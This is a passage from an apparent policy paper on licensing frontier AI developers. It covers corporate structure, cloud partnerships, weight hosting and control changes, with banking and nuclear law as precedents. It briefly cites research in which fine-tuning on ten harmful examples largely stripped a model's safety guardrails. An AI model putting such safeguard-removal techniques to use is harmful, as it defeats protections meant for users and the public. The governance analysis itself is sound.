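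**Licensing only the lab** would fail at Google if the lab meant DeepMind Technologies Limited. That company had net assets of £556 million at the end of 2024, but other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million, so it would need their money to pay a large fine. Revoking its license would achieve even less, because Google could order the same research from the same people through another subsidiary without anyone changing employers. X.AI Holdings LLC might be a better candidate if it still exists and has staff, but Musk could quickly overrule its managers.

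**An intermediate holding company** would sit between the parent and the companies that do frontier work, with its own board, staff and records. The regulator would license it and supervise everything below it, and would ask the parent only for funding, information and a promise not to interfere. DeepMind Technologies Limited already has its own directors and audited accounts, but it would still be a weak license holder. A new company would be just as weak unless it had real authority over people, model weights and training.

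### How banking law treats commercial parents

Since 2016, the Federal Reserve has required each foreign bank with at least $50 billion of US assets outside its branches to put its American subsidiaries under one US intermediate holding company. The holding company has its own board and must meet American capital rules. The Fed wanted enough money in the United States to absorb losses there, in case a troubled parent kept its cash at home. The Congressional Research Service counted ten such companies at the end of 2023.

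A foreign bank's US branches stay outside its intermediate holding company, so the bank can shrink that company by moving business to a branch. An AI group could likewise leave a training team outside the licensed company. The statute should therefore ban frontier training anywhere else in the group, whatever the parent calls the team.

The rules for commercial owners of thrifts are a closer precedent. Until 1999, a retailer or manufacturer could buy a single thrift without giving up its other businesses. Congress then barred new commercial owners but let existing ones stay. In 2010 it made the Fed their supervisor and let it require such an owner to move its financial businesses into an intermediate holding company. The Fed must require this if it cannot otherwise supervise those businesses properly or keep its supervision out of the commercial ones. For example, the Fed could then supervise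 a department store's credit-card business but not its retail business. The parent must still support the intermediate company financially.

Congress was more lenient with industrial loan companies, a kind of bank chartered by a few states, chiefly Utah. They can take insured deposits, but under a 1987 law the parent of a qualifying one is not a bank holding company, so a carmaker can own one without Fed supervision. State officials and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise the bank itself. Supporters argue that a rich commercial parent makes the bank safer, while critics object that nobody supervises the whole group. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 and withdrew its application two years later after strong opposition.

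In 2020 the FDIC partly filled the gap with a rule for new parent companies of banks outside the Fed's supervision. They had to promise to support the bank financially, accept examinations and hold fewer than half the seats on its board. Parent undertakings like these would suit an AI license well.

An exemption would be much riskier for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that exempt banking firms often grew quickly and changed their business, and Congress gradually brought more of them under the Bank Holding Company Act. If an AI law exempted parents that earn most of their revenue outside AI, it would leave out both Alphabet and SpaceX, but regulators would still supervise whoever controls their rivals OpenAI and Anthropic.

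### What Google's teams share

The best argument against an intermediate company at Google is that the teams work better together. After the Google Brain merger, Hassabis moved researchers onto shared codebases with defined goals, which helped Gemini outrank OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer.

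This is decent evidence for keeping the researchers in one organization, though Google also had plenty of computing power for Gemini. An intermediate company would also keep them together, but it is harder to tell how much they would lose by being legally separate from Search and Cloud.

**Chips.** Suppose Google has 100,000 chips in one region. Search needs 60,000 of them for 12 hours a day and 30,000 at night, and training uses the rest. Training then gets 40,000 chips by day and 70,000 by night, an average of 55,000. If the group split the chips permanently and Search kept 60,000, training would get only 40,000, or 27% less. (The real loss might be smaller, because a large run is hard to resize twice a day.)

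But the intermediate company does not need to own the chips. It could rent Search's 30,000 idle chips every night, as long as only its own staff could start a frontier run on them. Google Cloud would agree to stop a run when told to, as Pellan Compute did.

**Code.** If a Search engineer improves a shared program on Tuesday, the training team may want to use it that night. The intermediate company could take shared code but approve each change before using it for training, which might add three days. Over hundreds of changes, these delays could slow a project noticeably, but review would give the company a chance to catch a mistake or a deliberate flaw before it affected a model.

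The intermediate company should directly employ the safety staff and anyone who can start a training run or access the weights, and it could borrow the rest. A chip designer may work on Gemini one day a week and on Google Cloud products the rest, and moving everyone like that into the intermediate company would be disruptive and probably unnecessary. British nuclear licensees already use staff on loan, and Google DeepMind's British arm relies entirely on other companies' employees.

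Google's Search team may want to train Gemini further on its users' queries. If the team cannot have the weights, it must either send the data to the intermediate company, which raises privacy questions, or use a service that trains the model without revealing the weights. Either option would be slower than giving a Search engineer direct access, and would probably delay at least one product launch.

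Google can afford a larger and more experienced security team than a new subsidiary could build in a year. Moving the weights would be risky, and separate systems would need connections between them, each giving an attacker another way in. These are good reasons to leave the weights where they are and let Google's security team keep watching for intruders. The intermediate company would take over the keys and decide who gets access.

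A separate company could make the weights safer. If 3,000 people across the group can open them and only 400 need to, the company could remove access for the other 2,600. But the regulator could require Google LLC to make the same cut without creating a new company, so security is not a strong argument for or against separation. The stronger arguments for separation are that the regulator would know which people and records it supervises, and that a board concerned only with frontier AI would decide whether to lift a halt.

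### Different answers for Google and SpaceX

Google should probably start with a license for Google LLC, if the regulator confirms that that company has the functions it appears to have. The conditions would cover only frontier work, and Alphabet would undertake not to reverse a halt. This avoids a costly reorganization that may prove unnecessary.

The regulator should also set a test. Within six months, Google would have to produce a complete list of the people who can start a frontier run or open the weights, and pass a practice halt covering the Gemini app, Search and Cloud. The app alone has more than 950 million monthly users, so the drill should use a test version of the service. If Google cannot produce the list, or if a Search manager can keep a withdrawn model running, the regulator should require an intermediate company within 18 months. The new company would have to meet these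 conditions:

- It alone can authorize frontier training and release, and it holds the keys to every copy of the weights.
- It can direct everyone who does this work, including staff on loan, and the parent cannot withdraw key staff without agreeing on replacements.
- The parent's directors, employees and nominees hold fewer than half the seats on its board.
- It keeps its own records of training runs, safety tests and halts.
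- The parent pays for safety staff and an orderly shutdown in advance.

SpaceX has a stronger case for forming the company now, because xAI joined the group only in February and rocket engineers have little need for Grok's weights. Separation may get harder if SpaceX moves AI computing into orbit, which SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) argues its rockets and satellite factories can do cheaply and quickly. That plan would still allow an intermediate company, because SpaceX could build and launch the computers while the new company decided what to train on them.

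SpaceX should keep its data centers outside the new company. It has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Over a year that comes to $15 billion, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Grok's managers should not also run the machines that a competitor depends on. (Google has a similar conflict, since it owns part of Anthropic.)

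A separate board would be a weak check on Musk if he could dismiss it. SpaceX would own the new company and Musk controls SpaceX, but a promise from SpaceX alone would not bind him personally, so he should sign an undertaking too. Suppose the new company's board halts a Grok release on Friday and Musk has SpaceX replace the directors on Saturday. Under the rule proposed for Merrow, the release would stay halted until the regulator completed its review.

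## Cloud partners and investors with rights to the models

Undertakings from Alphabet or Musk would cover those who can overrule a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent them much of their computing power, own shares in them and sell access to their models. Although none of the three chooses either lab's directors, a cloud company could slow a training run by withholding computing power, and one with its own copy of a model might keep using it after the lab had withdrawn it.

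### Four roles that one partner can combine

Oxley Compute, the invented company with 12% of a lab's votes, also sold the lab $320 million of computing a year. Suppose it now stores the lab's weights in its data centers too, and has a contract that lets it build the lab's models into its own products. Oxley then has four roles, and each gives it a different kind of power:

| Role | What the partner could do | What the regulator should require |
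|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Vote, if its shares have votes | Nothing, unless its votes are enough for vetting or control |
| Seller of computing | Slow or stop the lab's work, or threaten to | Terms in the supply contract |
| Host of the weights | Leak a copy, or keep one running | Registration and inspections |
| Licensee of the technology | Use, change or sell the models | Contract terms if the lab can withdraw the model; a license if the partner can change it and release the result alone |

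Oxley holds enough votes for the regulator to vet it under the 10% rule proposed earlier. A pension fund with the same stake would get the same treatment, and neither would need a license.

Oxley sells computing, which doesn't involve deciding whether a model is safe, so if it needed a license, the regulator would be testing it on work it doesn't do. The regulator should instead require Oxley to agree in its contract with the lab to stop a training run when the lab tells it to, and to give, say, six months' notice before cutting the lab's capacity.

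Hosting should carry more obligations, because a thief could steal the same weights from Oxley's systems as from the lab's. Oxley should register, list its sites and the administrators who can reach the weights, meet a security standard and accept inspections. It should also report a suspected theft to the regulator and the lab within a day.

Most companies that sell computing power are also hosts, since a chip has to load a model's weights to run it. Some chips can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A seller could avoid registration by proving that this encryption works, but inspectors should try to read the weights themselves before accepting the claim.

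### Whether Microsoft controls OpenAI

Microsoft has all four roles at OpenAI. Its stake was 32.5% before a series of funding rounds and roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to PPC Land. The 27% stake was worth around $135 billion at the time. By June 30, 2026, the stake had fallen to about 25%, almost exactly the share of votes that is enough on its own to establish control of a company under US banking law.

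Whether Microsoft crosses that line depends first on whether its shares count as voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors, but ordinary shareholders may be able to remove them. If they can, the Federal Reserve would probably treat Microsoft's stock as voting stock. If they can't, Microsoft's stake counts only as equity, and at 25% it is below the one third at which the Fed presumes control.

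If Microsoft's shares in OpenAI carry votes, the Fed would generally put its stake higher than the reported 27%. That figure counted shares that employees and investors had a right to but did not yet own, while the Fed would generally count only Microsoft's own rights of that kind. For example, if the wider count came to 1,000 shares, including 245 held by Microsoft and 100 unexercised employee options, Microsoft would have 24.5% by that count and 27.2% (245 of 900) by the Fed's. A regulator should calculate the percentage from the share register, not from a press release.

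An initial public offering would dilute Microsoft's stake further. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, a 25% stake would become 22.5%. But the Fed also presumes control at lower stakes when the investor does a lot of business with the company, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

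At that rate, OpenAI's payments come to $40 billion a year. The Fed only allows an investor with 22.5% of the votes to account for less than 2% of a company's expenses, so OpenAI would have to spend more than $2 trillion a year for Microsoft to stay within the limit. The presumption would lapse only if Microsoft's stake fell below 5%. If Microsoft sold no shares, OpenAI would have to issue new shares equal to 80% of the enlarged company to dilute the stake that far.

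An AI regulator should care more about what Microsoft can make OpenAI do. None of the rights the companies have announced lets Microsoft order a training run, force a release or reverse a halt, so Microsoft would probably not be a controller under the AI test proposed earlier. Its informal power may be greater. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably did more to reverse the decision than its shares could have.

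### What Microsoft can do with OpenAI's models

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The two companies loosened their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft says it keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI's new products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, but OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

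The end of exclusivity is probably good for competition, but it makes the regulator's job harder because someone could steal the weights from each additional cloud company that runs OpenAI's models.

Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights covered OpenAI's model weights and the code for fine-tuning. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, they also extended to models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), subject to safety guardrails. Fortune reported that Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The agreement counted models meant only for internal use as research, so Microsoft may have had rights to models that OpenAI had decided not to release.

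The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that the April agreement removed the AGI clause. It is unclear whether the research rights now run to 2030, and what happened to a limit in the October terms. Under that limit, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the panel had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds, set well above the size of the systems developers then used to train leading models. Microsoft mentioned neither point when it announced the April terms, so a regulator should ask for the full contract.

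In at least one known case, Microsoft used an OpenAI model before the companies' joint safety board had approved it. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had. The board later approved the model, and nobody appears to have been hurt. But Microsoft had the model and its own reasons to hurry, and the joint board did not stop the test.

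Whether Microsoft needs its own license should therefore depend on what it does with the models:

- **It sells access to a model that OpenAI has released.** Microsoft needs no license, as long as it has registered as a host and must withdraw the model when OpenAI tells it to.
- **It builds the model into its office software and adds its own filters.** The answer is the same, because the model and OpenAI's power to withdraw it have not changed.
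- **It fine-tunes the weights and sells the result.** Microsoft needs a license unless OpenAI tests the new version and can refuse its release.
- **It trains a new frontier model with OpenAI's methods.** Microsoft needs a license like any other frontier developer.

The EU's one-third test relies on the amount of computing used, which is a poor guide to when fine-tuning becomes dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to break, but a company with the weights can try as often as it likes, and the lab can't see its attempts.

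This rule would not cover the thousands of businesses that fine-tune a model through a lab's own service. They never hold the weights, and the lab can check their training data and end their access.

A halt must also bind any company that licenses the model from the developer. Suppose OpenAI gives Microsoft a new model on Monday and OpenAI's safety committee halts it on Tuesday. If Microsoft's license runs through 2032 without exception, Microsoft could argue that it may keep using its copy. OpenAI's frontier AI license should therefore forbid it to give usable weights to anyone who has not agreed to stop using them when OpenAI or the regulator instructs them to. Because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft already exists, the statute would have to override any conflicting terms. Congress has more freedom to do this than California or New York, because the US Constitution restricts state laws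 that impair contracts.

Microsoft has its own safety staff and should be able to make its own decision if it disagrees with OpenAI's tests, which is a good reason to let it apply for a license to release the model itself. It would then have to show the regulator its evidence before the release.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when it went public on November 19, 2026. Their shares are all non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic has also promised to buy a minimum amount of computing from Amazon and Google each, and $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

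The three cloud companies have ties to both labs:

| Partner and lab | Stake or investment | Computing the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 25% in June 2026 | $250 billion, added in October 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, agreed in February 2026 | $138 billion, after an expansion of $100 billion over eight years |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
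| Google and Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion, committed in late 2025 | At least $44.9 billion |

Neither Amazon nor Google would control Anthropic under the Fed's presumptions, since they have no votes and each has much less than a third of the equity. Amazon also has notes convertible into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert only while it owns no more than 12%. Amazon already owns more than that, so by this account it cannot convert the remaining notes for now. A contract capped Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026).

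These limits keep the two companies from gaining control through shares, but do little to restrict what the contracts let them do. Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. Its commitment to Google averages about $1.4 billion a month and its commitment to Amazon about $900 million. If Anthropic halted a large training run for two months, it would still have to pay for the idle computers. It could reduce the loss by using them to serve customers, but a license holder paying for idle computers still has a reason to restart training early.

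Google's funding could add to the pressure. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and the other $30 billion if Anthropic reached milestones. Rijo found in the contracts that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, though the public copies omit the figures. Suppose a lab gets $5 billion only if its sales reach a target by December 31, and a failed safety test takes its best model off the market in November. The lab then stands to lose $5 billion by keeping the model off the market, even though the investor has no vote and may never mention the model.

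The regulator could remove most of this pressure by requiring two contract terms. The first would extend any milestone deadline by the length of any safety halt, and the second would let the lab postpone payments for computing that the halt leaves idle. Cloud companies would object to the second, with some justification, because they rely on these promised payments when they borrow to build data centers. A compromise might limit the postponement to 90 days and let the cloud company rent the machines to someone else in the meantime.

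Some of a cloud partner's power comes from selling the models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that its partners, which sell competing models, may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its business that help them compete. This matters for safety because a lab may hesitate to report a dangerous weakness in its model to a partner that makes a rival one. The partner should name a small security team to receive such warnings and forbid the team to share them with the people who build or sell the partner's own models.

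Non-voting stock can also become voting stock. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If one buyer bought both Amazon's and Google's stakes, it would have about 28% of the Class A shares, more than enough for control under banking law, but only about 14% of the general votes, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%. The Fed's rule for breaking up such blocks when they are sold would prevent this.

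### How competition authorities judged the partnerships

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships longer than any other part of government. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It can review a deal even if the buyer gains only "material influence," the ability to affect the other company's policy without controlling it. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes usually has material influence, because British company law lets that shareholder block certain resolutions. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It considers board seats, supply contracts and loans as well.

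Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law. The next is de facto control, where one company in practice decides another's policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

The CMA reached three decisions on partners of OpenAI and Anthropic:

- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** The partnership did not qualify for review, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the companies did not meet an alternative test based on market share. The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
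- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA found that Google had not gained material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control since. Without a change of level, it had no merger to review.

The Microsoft decision took 15 months, and the CMA said it was not giving the partnership a clean bill of health. These decisions are weak evidence about the partnerships today, because several terms have since changed and the stakes in Anthropic and contracts with it have grown much larger.

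In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff studied the same three partnerships and published a report in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to be the exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

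An AI regulator can use the FTC's findings as a list of clauses to look for. The British decisions are less useful because merger law covers changes in who influences a company, so a partner that has had the same power since 2019 may never trigger a review. Merger law can also exclude a partnership because the lab sells little in one country, even though a lab with few sales can still train a dangerous model.

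The larger gap is that some dangerous powers involve no influence over the lab. Suppose an administrator at Oxley can copy the weights without a second person's approval. This gives Oxley no extra say over the lab's prices, products or research, so a competition lawyer would see nothing to report. It would also be a mistake to infer such powers from influence. Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy does not show that Microsoft could restart a halted model.

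### How bank regulators examine suppliers

US bank regulators faced a similar problem when banks began sending their bookkeeping to outside computer companies. Under a 1962 law, now called the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine certain services that an outsider performs for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. The supplier doesn't get a bank charter, and the regulators don't judge whether it is fit to hold one. The bank must tell its regulator about the service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

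Regulators inspect only some suppliers, concentrating on those that serve many banks or perform critical work, and they share the examinations among themselves. Since 2022, suppliers have also had to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, certain services for four hours or more.

The federal regulator of credit unions had a similar power, but it expired at the end of 2001, and the agency has repeatedly asked Congress to restore it. In late 2023 a ransomware attack on one technology supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions. The regulator had no authority to inspect the supplier, though an inspection might not have prevented the attack.

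The European Union has gone further in finance. In November 2025 its supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies would therefore find it hard to argue that supervision by a customer's regulator is unworkable.

An AI regulator should copy the American approach for companies that host frontier weights. A single inspection of Amazon's cloud could cover its work for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and would cost less than separate inspections by each lab. It would also address a risk that neither lab can see alone. If one administrator's account can reach both labs' weights, a single theft could expose two of the world's most capable models.

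The bank comparison is weaker on timing. Bank regulators may learn of a contract a month after it starts, but AI inspectors should examine a host before it receives the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

Registration could also help the largest cloud companies and hurt smaller ones. Amazon can add an AI security inspection to the dozens it already undergoes. A company with 80 employees might decide not to host frontier models at all, which would leave the labs more dependent on the partners that already worry the FTC. The regulator can reduce this effect by requiring registration only from companies that hold usable frontier weights, and by publishing its security standard early enough for small companies to meet it. It should not lower the standard, because thieves will look for the host with the weakest security.

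### Whether binding partners weakens the license holder's responsibility

Adding duties for partners could leave nobody responsible for the result. A lab might stop checking its host's security because the regulator inspects it, while the host assumes the lab would have noticed any problem. Separate licenses for all five Pellan companies would have had the same weakness.

Banking law answers the objection by keeping a bank responsible for outsourced work as if it had done the work itself. In 2019 a hacker who had once worked for Amazon stole data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud. The next year the bank's regulator fined Capital One $80 million and did not fine Amazon. The result seems fair, because the bank had misconfigured its own defenses.

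An AI license should work the same way. The lab would answer for the safety of its models and the security of every copy it hands out, and its partners would also have a few specific duties. A good duty for Oxley would be "Stop the run within 15 minutes of the lab's instruction," because the logs will show whether Oxley did it. "Help keep the model safe" would be a bad one, since any failure would start an argument about how much help Oxley owed.

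This does not fully answer the objection, because Capital One could have moved its data to another cloud. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion over ten years, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave next month if an administrator has too much access. If the law made Anthropic alone responsible for Amazon's security, Anthropic would be penalized for failures it could not prevent. The regulator has more leverage over Amazon than any customer does, so it should inspect the host directly and give the lab the findings. The lab would then have to act on them, for example by withholding the next model until Amazon fixed the problem.

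Partners with their own licenses also need a clear division of responsibility. If Microsoft releases a modified OpenAI model and it helps someone build a weapon, each company may blame the other's training. The simplest rule is that each company is responsible for the versions it releases. OpenAI would also have to tell Microsoft about any dangerous flaw in the original model within a day of finding it, and would be responsible if it did not.

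Suppose an Oxley administrator copies a lab's weights on Saturday. Oxley discovers the theft on Sunday but tells nobody until Thursday. The regulator fines Oxley for reporting late and may suspend its registration, which would stop it from hosting other frontier models until it fixes the problem. The lab still has to find out what the thief has, warn the government and show why its own monitoring missed the copy. It can use its contract with Oxley to recover the cost, but its claim would be much weaker if it had given the administrator the decryption keys to save its engineers time.

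## Splitting, restructuring or selling a licensed developer

A regulator chooses a license holder based on how the group works at the time, but the owners can later sell the company, divide it or let a rival hire its staff. Some groups will also have a reason to restructure before they apply. If a law covers only large developers, a group can try to avoid it by splitting one large company into several small ones.

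### A law for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to models above a computing threshold, because training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at math and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computation used to produce synthetic training data. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models, and legislators can follow it more easily.

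Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A lab may guard a research secret badly, fail to vet new employees or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Merrow Holdings, for example, cut the safety budget and replaced the directors of Merrow Labs without creating a new model. This is a good argument for license conditions that cover all of a company's frontier work.

One proposal includes a sample law that would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. The figure is only an illustration, and under the proposal lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

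### Four sister companies at $300 million each

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. Suppose a group splits its lab into four sister companies that each spend $300 million a year. Each company is below the $1 billion threshold, so the law covers the group only if their spending is added together, for a total of $1.2 billion.

The sample wording doesn't mention affiliates, so on a literal reading the split would work. However, the paper says elsewhere that a law could cover closely related groups of companies. As with ARI's blueprint, lawmakers could fix the wording by adding up spending across affiliates. They would also have to count individuals as controllers, or a founder who personally owned all four might argue that the companies had no common parent.

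The sum of the affiliates' spending should exclude payments between them. Suppose one company spends $700 million, including $400 million on computing from a sister company, which spends all of that on running the machines. Adding the two companies' spending gives $1.1 billion, but only $700 million has left the group.

Adding up the spending shows that the group needs a license, but not which company should hold it. Licensing all four would divide responsibility, as separate licenses would at Pellan. The statute should instead require the group to propose one holder. None of the four companies should be allowed to train frontier models until the regulator accepts the proposal.

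### Four ways to look past separate companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this sort of evasion. They name four, which differ a good deal in how useful they would be to an AI regulator:

| Doctrine | What someone has to show | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Usually, that an owner dominated the company and used it for fraud or a similar wrong | A court | After harm, in a lawsuit |
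| Substantive consolidation | That creditors treated the companies as one, or that untangling their finances would hurt every creditor | A bankruptcy court | After the companies become insolvent |
| Integrated enterprise | Some combination of connected operations, shared managers, central control of labor relations and common ownership | The National Labor Relations Board, subject to court review | Usually after a dispute begins |
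| Common control in banking | Enough votes, a majority of the board, or a controlling influence | The Federal Reserve | Before a purchase, if the buyer complies |

**Veil piercing** makes owners pay a company's debts. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) involved a maneuver much like the four-way split. A pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable, though it let the pedestrian amend his complaint. An AI group with four properly run companies could make the same defense.

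**Substantive consolidation** pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy. The test in the table comes from the case they cite, *Owens Corning* (2005), in which the appeals court refused to consolidate the companies. Some other courts use looser tests. The doctrine determines how much each creditor gets, so it would help little in deciding which company needs a license, and it would never apply to four solvent companies with orderly accounts.

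The integrated enterprise test is a much closer match. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court looked at the combined receipts of a group of commonly owned radio stations, which were well above the labor board's threshold for taking a case. An AI regulator could add up a group's research spending in the same way. It would look for central control of training and releases instead of central control of labor relations. It should also be able to open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint.

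**Common control** is the best of the four for licensing because it applies before anyone is hurt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions requiring prior notice*, the Fed also presumes that companies under common control are acting together when they buy shares in a bank. If the four sister companies each bought 7% of a bank's voting shares, the Fed would treat them as one buyer with 28% unless they rebutted the presumption.

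Under a broader US merger-filing rule, officials disregard any device that companies use to avoid their obligations and look at the substance of the deal (quoted in a letter from three US senators to the antitrust agencies, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal 2026). An AI statute could include the same rule as a backstop. But officials have to prove that the purpose was avoidance, and a group can nearly always find another reason for a reorganization, whereas a rule that automatically adds affiliates together requires no proof of motive.

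### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan think bad-faith evasion would be "particularly obvious" in AI because few companies are at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States. They are probably right about well-known labs. A group would find it hard to hide $1.2 billion of spending, the data centers it paid for and several hundred researchers.

Officials can suspect that a deal was designed to avoid regulation long before they can prove it. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would license technology from the startup Groq and hire several of its executives. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and the investigation was still open in September 2026, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). A developer could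 train and release a frontier model in those nine months.

Evasion would also be harder to spot near the threshold. Four companies in three countries that spend $260 million each would together spend just over $1 billion and might look like an ordinary multinational. The paper also concedes that dangerous capabilities could spread to models well behind the frontier. A regulator would then have many more companies to watch, and the argument that evasion is obvious would be much weaker.

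### Approval, consent or notice

A similar problem arises if a company changes owners after the regulator has licensed it. US law offers two models for requiring approval beforehand, one for banks and one for nuclear plants. The alternative is notice without approval, such as New York's renewed disclosure statement after a model changes owners or OpenAI's promise to tell a state attorney general about certain governance changes.

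| | Buying control of a bank | Transferring control of a nuclear license | Simple notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | 25% of any class of votes, and often 10% | Any direct or indirect transfer of control | Whatever events the law lists |
| What the parties must do | Give 60 days' written notice | Get written consent | Tell the regulator |
| What happens if the regulator is silent | The buyer can generally go ahead | The transfer cannot go ahead | The change goes ahead |

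Calder, a hypothetical software company, signs a contract on March 1 to buy 60% of the votes in Tarn, which holds a frontier AI license. Under simple notice, Calder could take over the same day. Under the banking procedure, it could generally take over on April 30 if it filed a complete notice on March 1. Under the nuclear procedure, it would have to wait for an answer, however long that took.

Bank regulators can disapprove the purchase after receiving notice of it, as the Federal Reserve explains. The definition of an acquisition is broad, and includes a pledge of voting shares and an increase in someone's percentage because the company bought back other people's shares. If an investor has 24 of 100 voting shares and the company buys back five of the others, the investor's stake rises from 24% to 25.3%. The Fed also presumes that someone who acquires a defaulted loan secured by voting shares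 has acquired the shares. An AI regulator should copy this, since a founder who borrows against a controlling stake could lose it to a lender that nobody has vetted.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that the new holder of a nuclear license is qualified before approving a transfer. The applicant must supply much of the information required for a first license. The rule also covers indirect transfers, such as placing a new holding company above the licensee, according to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*. These reviews are fairly routine. The NRC has handled more than 115 reactor license transfer applications since it approved the sale of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 1999, according to its *Reactor License Transfers*.

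When a plant's license is transferred, nuclear regulators mostly check whether the new holder can pay for operation and dismantling, because a transfer seldom changes the plant's workers or procedures. That emphasis would be wrong for AI, because a buyer may want to move the researchers in the first month. NRC guidance on licenses for source material, such as uranium, did not even require approval for the sale of a licensee's parent company if the licensee kept its name and much the same people in its daily work. At Tarn, that test would miss a new owner who kept every researcher but ordered them to restart a halted run.

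Anyone seeking control of a license holder should first need the AI regulator's consent, as nuclear law requires, but the regulator should normally have to decide within 60 days. A failing lab may run out of money sooner. If Tarn has three weeks of cash left and Calder offers it $400 million, the regulator could let Calder lend the money at once but receive no voting rights until the deal is approved. Tarn could then keep paying its safety staff during the review.

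### Changes without an ordinary buyer

**A public listing** often doesn't change who controls the company, as with Tarn's. In that case, notifying the regulator should be enough, as long as the regulator first checks the new charter for special shares like Anthropic's.

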